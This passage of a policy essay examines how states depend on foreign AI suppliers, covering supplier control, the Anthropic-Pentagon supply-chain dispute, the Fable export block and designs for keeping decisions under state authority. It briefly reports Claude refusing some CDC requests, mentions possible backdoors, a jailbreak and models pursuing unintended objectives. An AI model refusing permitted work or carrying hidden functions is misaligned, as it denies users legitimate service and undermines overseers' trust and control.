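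Some evidence also suggests that the choice of supplier matters less than it seems. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models of different national origins everyday dilemmas about topics such as education and relationships. The mix of values behind their choices was almost identical, with a correlation of about 1. However, two models with the same overall mix can still disagree on particular cases, and none of the dilemmas involved rationing electricity or choosing a target. If the result extends to public decisions, switching suppliers would do little to change the values behind a state's automated decisions, and agencies in many countries would be relying on models with much the same priorities.

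### Missing field evidence

All of these experiments used invented cases or old records, and most tested models as the developer sold them. An army or a ministry adds its own instructions, data and software. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts, states that its results don't predict the behaviour of systems adapted for military use. No public study seems to trace a real strike, power cut or benefit refusal to a model's leaning, and the errors at Minab and in Robodebt had other causes.

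The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because hardly anyone could find one. A claimant who is refused can't see that another model would have approved her claim. An agency could check for such cases fairly cheaply by running two suppliers' models on the same 1,000 closed cases and counting how often their recommendations differ. It would then need to give each model's recommendations to a separate group of caseworkers to see how many of the differences remain after human review.

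## When a supplier or its government can restrict the system

A supplier or its government can cut off access to a model even when the model's outputs reflect the values of the public it serves. A Danish hospital might sort referrals with an American model that ranks patients just as Danish doctors would. The hospital would still lose the model if the US government forbade the developer to serve foreigners. Conversely, a ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own computers may get the Chinese government's view of Taiwan from it, but neither that government nor the developer can switch it off.

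Supplier control is the power of a developer, or of the government it answers to, to restrict, alter or withdraw a system that others rely on. It takes five main forms, and their effects depend partly on who runs the model.

| Form | What the supplier does | If the buyer runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Forbids certain uses in the contract | The terms still apply, but the supplier may not see a breach |
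| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline certain requests | The refusals remain |
| Silent updates | Changes the model without telling the buyer | The copy stays the same until the buyer replaces it |
| Withdrawal of access | Closes the account or ends the service | The copy keeps running, but support may stop |
| Hidden functions | Builds in a feature the buyer doesn't know about | The feature may still work |

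Trained refusals are closest to carried values because both come from training, but a user notices a refusal. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem.

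An update can be harder to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model without changing the name, found that it had become excessively flattering, and reversed the update within days. Flattery is easy to spot in a chatbot, but a caseworker who saw 30 cases a week probably wouldn't notice if an update made a model approve 77 per cent of benefit claims instead of 80. That change would give at least 3,000 of every 100,000 claimants a different recommendation.

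Hidden functions are the hardest to rule out. If one prompt in a million triggers a function, a buyer who tests 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. An organisation that sends the model three million prompts a day would trigger it about three times daily.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, under terms that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the bans technically. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months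 of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that legislators hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully hold people's travel records, purchases and public posts in separate files, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person in a city.

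Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 required the department's AI contracts to permit any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept this term. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use through the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

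Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, while the military was still using Claude in Maven.

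Civilian agencies quickly complied. The Treasury removed Claude within a week, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibited its use. Staff at these agencies lost the tool because their own government cut it off. Anthropic hadn't withdrawn it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), refers more broadly to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

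In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising them, and that they had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still negotiating a contract with Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, and wrote that they were "very close here".

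Evidence in Lin's court contradicted Michael's memo, which had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation and that the model might contain backdoors. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude Gov, Anthropic couldn't access it, change it or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic had to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use. The government backed away from the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. A foreign ministry that buys such a model faces the same uncertainty, with much less legal power over the company.

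The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that FASCSA doesn't require bad intent, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and the company's theoretical ability to supply updates.

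The specific evidence for the Pentagon's fear is thin. The refusals at the CDC involved a different version of Claude. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority's general point is stronger. A developer can restrict what a user does through training alone, even if it never changes the model again.

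The dispute is unresolved as of the latest reports, from late November 2026. Lin's injunction still blocks the first designation and the wider ban, but the FASCSA designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

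The Pentagon has told the BBC that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, and it has removed them from Maven. On 20 November, Michael said the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two bans in the court record, and he didn't explain the difference.

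### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected governments should decide how a country uses force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut the budget, but neither can replace a company's chief executive whose views on autonomous weapons they dislike. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

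A commander also needs to know in advance that a system will work. Michael says Anthropic told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call the company in real time for any exception to the bans. A ship's crew with 92 seconds to stop a missile can't make that call. An army that buys from 50 software companies might also have to fight under 50 sets of company rules that no legislature has debated. And a company allowed to refuse to help with surveillance could later refuse to help defend an ally whose government it dislikes.

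In Anthropic's defence, a developer often knows more about a model's failures than the buyer does. If the developer expects the model to mistake civilians for soldiers, selling it to choose targets would be reckless even where the law allows it. The word "lawful" also offers less protection than it seems to, because the Pentagon writes some of the rules itself, including its directive on autonomous weapons, and can change them.

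People may also refuse to build something they think is wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that software could replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. A supplier's refusal may then be one of the few checks left. Punishing that refusal could also discourage developers from adopting safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials gave the D.C. Circuit this warning about its ruling.

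The two arguments conflict less than the two parties do. Amodei and Lin both accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, which is most of what the democratic argument requires. The democratic argument hardly justifies forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. The argument for the maker justifies declining a sale or stating limits in advance, but not secretly changing a system after an army has come to depend on it, which Anthropic never claimed a right to do.

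The problem would be harder if every capable supplier set the same limits, because the government couldn't switch to another. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as firm as they sound, it is hard to see why the Pentagon found Anthropic's unacceptable. OpenAI's summary of its limits doesn't show who decides whether a use breaks them.

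### Buying from abroad

Americans can vote for one side of this dispute, but citizens of other countries can't, even when their own armed forces use the same software. Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven worth about $300 million on 27 November, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Its defence minister said that the Polish armed forces would keep the servers and data and hold "all the keys", but nobody has independently checked this claim.

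Keeping the servers in Poland makes a sudden shutdown harder, but Palantir still writes the software. If updates stopped in the third year, Maven might keep running, but Polish staff could struggle to fix faults or connect new sensors. They could also lose part of the system because of a dispute that didn't involve Poland. The Pentagon removed Claude from its own Maven for reasons unrelated to Poland, and a similar dispute could affect a foreign army's version if it relied on an American model.

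### The block on Fable

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order relied on export control law and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A hospital using Fable 5 would therefore have lost access even if it was American.

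Anthropic confirmed the order and the shutdown. The reason for the order is less certain because the public account comes from the company. Anthropic said officials knew of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, but gave only verbal evidence. The company tested the method and found that it exposed a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. In its view, recalling models over such narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The government may have had information it didn't share, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

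The practical damage was probably limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, so few institutions could have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models still worked. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users, including cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A grid operator among them would have lost help with its network security but kept supplying power. The same order a year later could have done much more harm, because a hospital might by then have built its referral system around the model and reassigned the staff who used to sort the letters. The Fable line returned, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac.

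Foreign governments saw the episode mainly as evidence of their dependence. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held that same month. It reports that the main concern abroad was an American "kill switch", not what the models could do. The memo says this strengthened the case for AI sovereignty, a state's capacity to make independent choices about the AI it depends on. It doesn't measure how many governments changed their plans.

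### The prosecutor's email

Ordinary office software can be cut off in the same way. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. US sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the people they name. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

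Microsoft confirmed that Khan had lost access to its services and said it had been in contact with the court throughout, but denied ever suspending services to the court as a whole. Microsoft didn't fully explain who had disconnected the account, so the common claim that it shut down the court's email goes beyond the evidence. The court still took the risk seriously. In October 2025, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source alternative.

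One confirmed disconnection is a small loss for an institution, although it matters a great deal to the person concerned. A hospital could manage if its director lost an email account. But if the sanctions named the hospital itself, it could lose its calendars, shared files and any AI service that ran through the same supplier in one day. An army could lose the system it used to order fuel. None of this would depend on the software's values, since a supplier can also cut off software that has none, such as an email program.

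### Radios in solar inverters

The inverter case concerns hidden functions, and the evidence for it is weaker. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Many connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can update and repair them. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who took apart Chinese-made inverters had found communication devices that the product documents did not list. They had also found undocumented cellular radios in some batteries. Such a device could let someone bypass the firewall that a utility uses to block outside connections.

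Reuters relied on two unnamed people, didn't name the manufacturers and couldn't establish how many devices the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy acknowledged that manufacturers often fail to disclose all of a product's functions, but said this might not be malicious. China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations. No public evidence shows that anyone used the radios to disrupt a grid. A manufacturer might have fitted a standard circuit board without listing every part.

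A supplier may not need a hidden radio to disable equipment. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, cutting off the affected households' solar power. The episode was connected with a dispute over sales rights between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Reuters couldn't determine how many inverters had stopped working.

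The danger to a grid operator depends on how many inverters stop together. A typical home inverter might supply 5 kilowatts at noon in June, so losing 440,000 of them at once would remove 2.2 GW, the same loss that triggered automatic power cuts in the earlier example of a 30 GW grid. The same shutdown at night would remove no solar generation.

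## What a state can do to keep its decisions its own

No country makes everything its AI depends on. Even the United States and China, which produce all the leading models, rely on factories in Taiwan and on specialised foreign machines for printing chips, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). But a state can have AI sovereignty, the capacity to make independent choices about the AI it depends on, without being self-sufficient. A ministry that buys an American model but could move to a French one within a month has some of this capacity. Decision sovereignty is narrower. It means that the state keeps final authority over a particular decision, whichever model its staff use.

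A country can have sovereignty over its AI models without having it over its decisions, or the reverse. It could train its own model but let that model settle benefit claims that no official ever reopens. Another could rent a foreign model to sort the post while its officials decide every claim from the original documents.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines decision sovereignty for armed forces as control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models and reviewers, which version runs, when the system refuses or escalates a request, what it records, and who gives final approval. If a vendor decides the first five, an officer who approves every strike controls only the final approval.

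### A national model

A state that trains its own model can choose the training text, the people who rate the model's answers and the requests it refuses, and no foreign company can cut off its access. But matching the leading developers is extremely expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year since 2020. If a run costs $300 million in 2026, it would cost about $1 billion in 2027 and $13 billion in 2029. At the slower average rate since 2016, a factor of 2.4 each year, the 2029 run would still cost about $4 billion. Shortages of power and capital may slow this growth, but a state that paid for one model would soon have to pay much more for the next.

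Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance roughly every eight months, which cuts it to an eighth in two years. A determined state could therefore build a model about as capable as the leading ones of a few years ago. Such a model might be good enough to summarise claimants' letters, but not to find the flaws in a power company's software before an attacker with a newer model does.

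Heavy spending hasn't made states independent in AI so far. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and has its own model family, Falcon. It still uses American chips, and it accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The European Union plans four or five computing sites with about 100,000 processors each. Even five would have fewer processors in total than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000.

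A home-built model may not reflect the public's values either, as the Chinese models with American leanings show. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds that a system can come to pursue objectives its developers didn't intend, even if no adversary interferes with its training. The state would have to test its own model as carefully as a foreign one.

### Open-weight models, run and adapted at home

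An open-weight model costs far less. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with enough computers can run a copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, just about fitting on 20 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Running the model takes additional memory, and a service for a whole government would need many copies, but it would still use far fewer chips than the 100,000 in a typical training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national service at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and they describe such figures as orders of magnitude.

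The developer can't switch off a copy of a model running on the state's own machines, but it may keep its next model private. China could restrict later releases, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store weights they have lawfully obtained and keep computers that can run them, rather than rely on a download site.

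A stored model also falls behind. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the versions on sale would probably complete less of the attack. The gap matters much more to a team defending a power grid than to an office that wants letters translated.

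Running a model inside the country doesn't change its values. To change them, the state can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on local examples. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs less than $10 million per model.

The simplified formula for post-training gives an idea of how much correction a model might need. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, Qwen favoured China by 2.91 in log-odds. With *β* at 0.25, the scores from local raters would have to push the other way by:

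2.91 × 0.25 ≈ 0.73

When about 67 per cent of raters prefer the answer less favourable to China, their preferences produce a score difference of that size, which in the ideal case would be enough to make Qwen neutral.

This result would apply only to the kind of question the raters saw. If they corrected answers about border disputes, the model might still rate a policy lower because of who supports it. The state therefore needs people who can test the adapted model on real work. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of independent testing and of training skilled staff at tens of millions of dollars a year, so checking the model may cost more than adapting it.

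### Models as replaceable parts

Wei and Shu accept that armed forces will use commercial models and concentrate on the system around them. In their design, models supply analysis, while the state owns the software and rules that determine how anyone uses it. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo shows what each of the six layers might do:

1. The input and provenance layer records where each piece of data came from, how reliable the source is and how uncertain the information is. The cargo list, the intercepted signals and the public web pages would each keep a label.
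2. The analytical model layer contains one or more models, bought or home-built, which produce summaries, warnings or options but no commands. Two models from different developers could read the same cargo list.
3. The sovereign orchestration layer is state-controlled software that chooses a model for each task and converts the answers into a common format. If one model identified nuclear components and the other machine tools, this software would send the case to a person.
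4. The constraint and review layer applies the state's own rules. One rule might require an analyst to trace any claim about nuclear weapons to its original source.
5. The authorisation layer blocks any serious action that rests on a model's output alone. A designated officer would have to approve the boarding.
6. The audit and rollback layer stores the model's version, the prompts, the rules that applied, what people changed and what happened. Investigators could find the fault, and staff could return to an earlier version.

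Final authorisation would not have been enough in the real case, because people had already begun preparing the interception. The source labels would probably have helped more by showing officers that the claim came from a chatbot. But the analyst could have used a chatbot outside the system and typed in its answer as her own, so the design works only if staff don't bypass it.

Wei and Shu suggest that buyers check whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The common format makes this easier because the rest of the software doesn't depend on one supplier's way of answering. But the models may still perform differently. Suppose a benefits agency accepts a model's recommendation without a second check when the model reports at least 90 per cent confidence. If the old model is wrong in 5 per cent of those cases and its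 replacement in 12 per cent, the errors in 10,000 such cases rise from 500 to 1,200, even though the agency's rules haven't changed. The agency would need to retest its thresholds on cases with known answers every time it switched models.

A replacement from the same country may also offer little protection, because a single government order could block both suppliers. If each has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, the chance of losing both that year may be close to 5 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if the causes were unrelated.

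The design addresses foreign values only where the state's rules contain its own priorities, such as the value *w* of an hour's electricity to one person. Otherwise the state may replace one company's priorities with another's, which may be much the same. The orchestration software can also become a new dependency, because if a company like Palantir writes and maintains it, the state can easily replace the language model but would struggle to replace Palantir. Nobody has publicly tested the design. Wei and Shu present it as a conceptual argument, based on a proprietary framework whose internal methods they don't disclose, and they give no costs.

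### Access agreements and tested fallback

A government can also ask the supplier's government for a guarantee. It might seek an exemption from export restrictions for its hospitals and grid operators, or a promise of 90 days' notice before any withdrawal. The United States has already exempted certain trusted partners from the Fable block of June 2026, within two weeks and only for the more specialised of the two models.

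In return for the guarantee, a state would mostly have to make political concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski expect demands for security commitments, limits on Chinese technology or changes to what the state buys. The other government could also break the guarantee in a crisis, when it matters most. They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. With AI, a private company must keep the promise too. Suppliers have a commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers, who bring in a growing share of their revenue, but the June order overrode it.

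Neighbouring states could pool their money and share computers, models and staff, which Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend. This is cheaper for each state, but they then depend on one another and must agree on whose hospital gets priority when the computers are full.

Whatever a state negotiates, it needs a fallback in case the model becomes unavailable. Suppose a hospital receives 600 referrals a day, and its staff can sort only 200 by hand. After ten working days without the model, 4,000 referrals are waiting. If the restored system can sort 800 a day, it needs another 20 days to clear them while new ones arrive. The hospital could keep enough trained staff to sort the urgent referrals, or store a simpler model that it can run itself. Wei and Shu note that a system that stops when its model is unavailable may be safer than one that carries on without its checks, but the institution is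 stuck if it has no replacement for the system.

A hospital can find out whether its fallback works by switching off its AI model for a day without warning the staff. This will cause some delays, so managers will be tempted to rely instead on a written plan, which may work only if a nurse remembers a procedure she last used four years ago.

### Procurement rules

A state can use its power as a customer to set rules for the AI it buys. Under the American "unbiased AI" order of July 2025, the language models that federal agencies buy must give truthful answers and indicate when an answer is uncertain, and developers must not build partisan judgements into them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the rules may have to pay for the model's removal. The order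 allows exceptions for national security systems, but in its January 2026 strategy the Pentagon also rejected tuning that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts".

These rules address a model's values, but they leave the government to decide what counts as neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its standard of neutrality reflects one administration's politics. It also doesn't settle harder cases, such as whether a model that rates a Russian-backed cyber platform as untrustworthy is biased or sensible.

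A narrower clause would be easier to enforce. An immigration service could require that, where an applicant's country has no bearing on the claim, changing only the country must not change the model's recommendation. If the service tested 300 such cases, chosen at random from its files, and found no changes, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the recommendation would change in fewer than 1 per cent of them overall. That could still affect up to 1,000 people in 100,000 applications, so the service might want more tests.

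To limit supplier control, the contract has to cover changes to the system. Wei and Shu report that American acquisition guidance already stresses control over versions, the right to return to an earlier version, and evaluation of a new version before it goes into use. A small country may struggle to get such terms because it lacks the US government's buying power and legal authority over the companies. A ministry that buys 2,000 licences may have to accept the standard contract unless it buys jointly with other governments.

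### A behaviour code for military models

Procurement rules mostly test a finished model, but a state could instead help write the rules that shape it during training. Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, proposes this in an article for War on the Rocks, according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. He describes a double alignment problem, in which the armed forces must serve the constitutional state and the AI systems they use must serve human aims. Armed forces and AI systems can both do great harm, and both need some independence to do their work. Outsiders can't easily see how either makes decisions, and have to judge both partly by how they perform in training.

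Anthropic already uses a document it calls a constitution to shape how its Claude models behave. Lipsky argues that it focuses on values and principles and lacks the firm rules and division of powers in the US Constitution, which establishes who may decide what. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, parts of Claude's constitution, such as the prohibitions on harming others, are impractical for the military, though Anthropic says the document doesn't apply to special-purpose models.

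Lipsky offers two ways to fill the gap. The Pentagon could build operating instructions into its AI systems that reflect constitutional rules, laws and military policy. Or military experts and developers could write a behaviour code for military models, which the developers would use in training. He considers the code more ambitious because it would shape a model from the start, instead of adding instructions to one trained for other purposes. If a captain asked for a plan to strike a target outside her area, a model trained on such a code might refer her to the commander with authority over that area, instead of only judging whether the strike seemed harmful.

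Training can't guarantee that the model will follow the code, and a model may have no way to verify who is typing. Who writes the code also matters. If the Pentagon did so alone, it could remove an inconvenient limit as easily as it can revise a directive. Lipsky recognises that civilian officials might misuse military AI, and suggests a body modelled on the civilian commission and congressional oversight that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created for nuclear weapons. It could be a select committee of Congress or a commission of several government bodies, with a fixed term so that it wouldn't develop permanent interests. This would be a better answer to the Anthropic dispute than letting a company or a defence secretary set the limits.

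An American code would not solve the problem for foreign buyers. Poland's armed forces, for example, could end up with a model trained to follow American law and American lines of command. They would need their own version, or at least the right to read the code and test the model against Polish rules.

### Combining the options

The options address different risks, so a state will usually need several of them.

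| Option | Foreign values | Supplier control |
|---|---|---|
| National model | Partly, because the training text may still be foreign | Mostly, though the state still imports chips |
| Open-weight model run at home | No | Yes, for the copy it holds |
| Open-weight model adapted at home | Partly, on the tasks it tests | Yes, for the copy it holds |
| Replaceable models in a state-owned system | Only if the state's rules set the priorities | Yes, if it has a replacement that the same government can't block |
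| Access agreement | No | Partly, while the promise holds |
| Tested fallback | No | Yes, for as long as staff or a simpler system can cope |
| Procurement rules on behaviour | Partly | No, unless the contract also covers versions and withdrawal |
| Military behaviour code | Partly, if the state helps to write it | No |
| Foreign closed model in a domestic data centre | No | Very little |

States often buy domestic data centres, which may protect private records, but they still depend on the foreign supplier, as Poland does with Maven. According to an index of national AI programmes that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, countries that build data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up dependent on another layer of American technology.

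### Objections to sovereignty

Most public decisions don't need a frontier model. A benefits agency, for example, could check payslips with an open-weight model from last year. Critics may see sovereignty as an expensive slogan, and they would be right about national models that try to match the leaders, which few states can afford. The cost objection is more serious for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model could review code and help staff decide which repairs are most urgent, but they warn that attackers may have a better one.

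Local values can also be a pretext for censorship. A government could follow China's example by calling criticism of its leaders foreign and having models trained to avoid it. A state can guard against this by limiting what it controls. A legislature can decide how much weight a power company gives to households and factories, and publish the number, without deciding what a chatbot may tell people about history. Even then, officials might present discrimination against a minority as a local priority. Courts would need to be able to strike down such a rule, and in many countries they aren't independent enough to do so.

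If 50 countries adapt their own models, shared safety rules may also become harder to maintain. Each country could remove safeguards it found inconvenient, and a developer that discovered a dangerous fault couldn't fix every copy. Variety also has a safety benefit, since 50 countries using one model would all share its blind spots. Wei and Shu suggest that allies use different models but agree on compatible ways to record sources, apply limits, keep logs and authorise actions. But common logs don't stop someone from using a model with its safeguards removed to attack a hospital, so states would still need joint rules for the most dangerous abilities.

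Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, expects states to fall behind mainly because they fail to deploy the AI available to them, not because they fail to build their own. On this view, a country can lose more sovereignty by rejecting foreign AI than by depending on it. A tax office that can't detect evasion leaves the government with less money for all its policies, and a grid operator with poor cyber defences may lose control of its equipment to an attacker. The institute still wants countries to have some computing power of their own for critical functions.

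The institute is probably right about much routine work, such as translation and searching for software flaws. Its argument is weaker for decisions like refusing asylum or choosing a target. If a foreign model in practice determines the outcome, a country gains little independence by working faster. A government can adopt AI widely and still decide case by case how much authority to give it.

### Keeping a decision with people

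Every state can choose not to delegate a particular decision to AI. This keeps the model's values and the supplier's power out of that decision, but only if officials work from the original evidence instead of an AI summary.

A state can automate some decisions and keep the rest for officials. A benefits agency might let software approve straightforward claims and have officials decide every claim that might be refused, much as Canada does with visitor visas. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and 15,000 of them need an official for two hours each. That is 30,000 hours a year, or the work of about 18 people. A poor country may find even that hard to pay for, and claimants will wait longer if the agency hires too few officials.

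A ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile can decide only whether to switch the gun to automatic. A planned strike on a building leaves much more time, so an army could have officers choose the target themselves from independent evidence. The army would have to accept fewer strikes a day and keep training officers to choose targets without the software.
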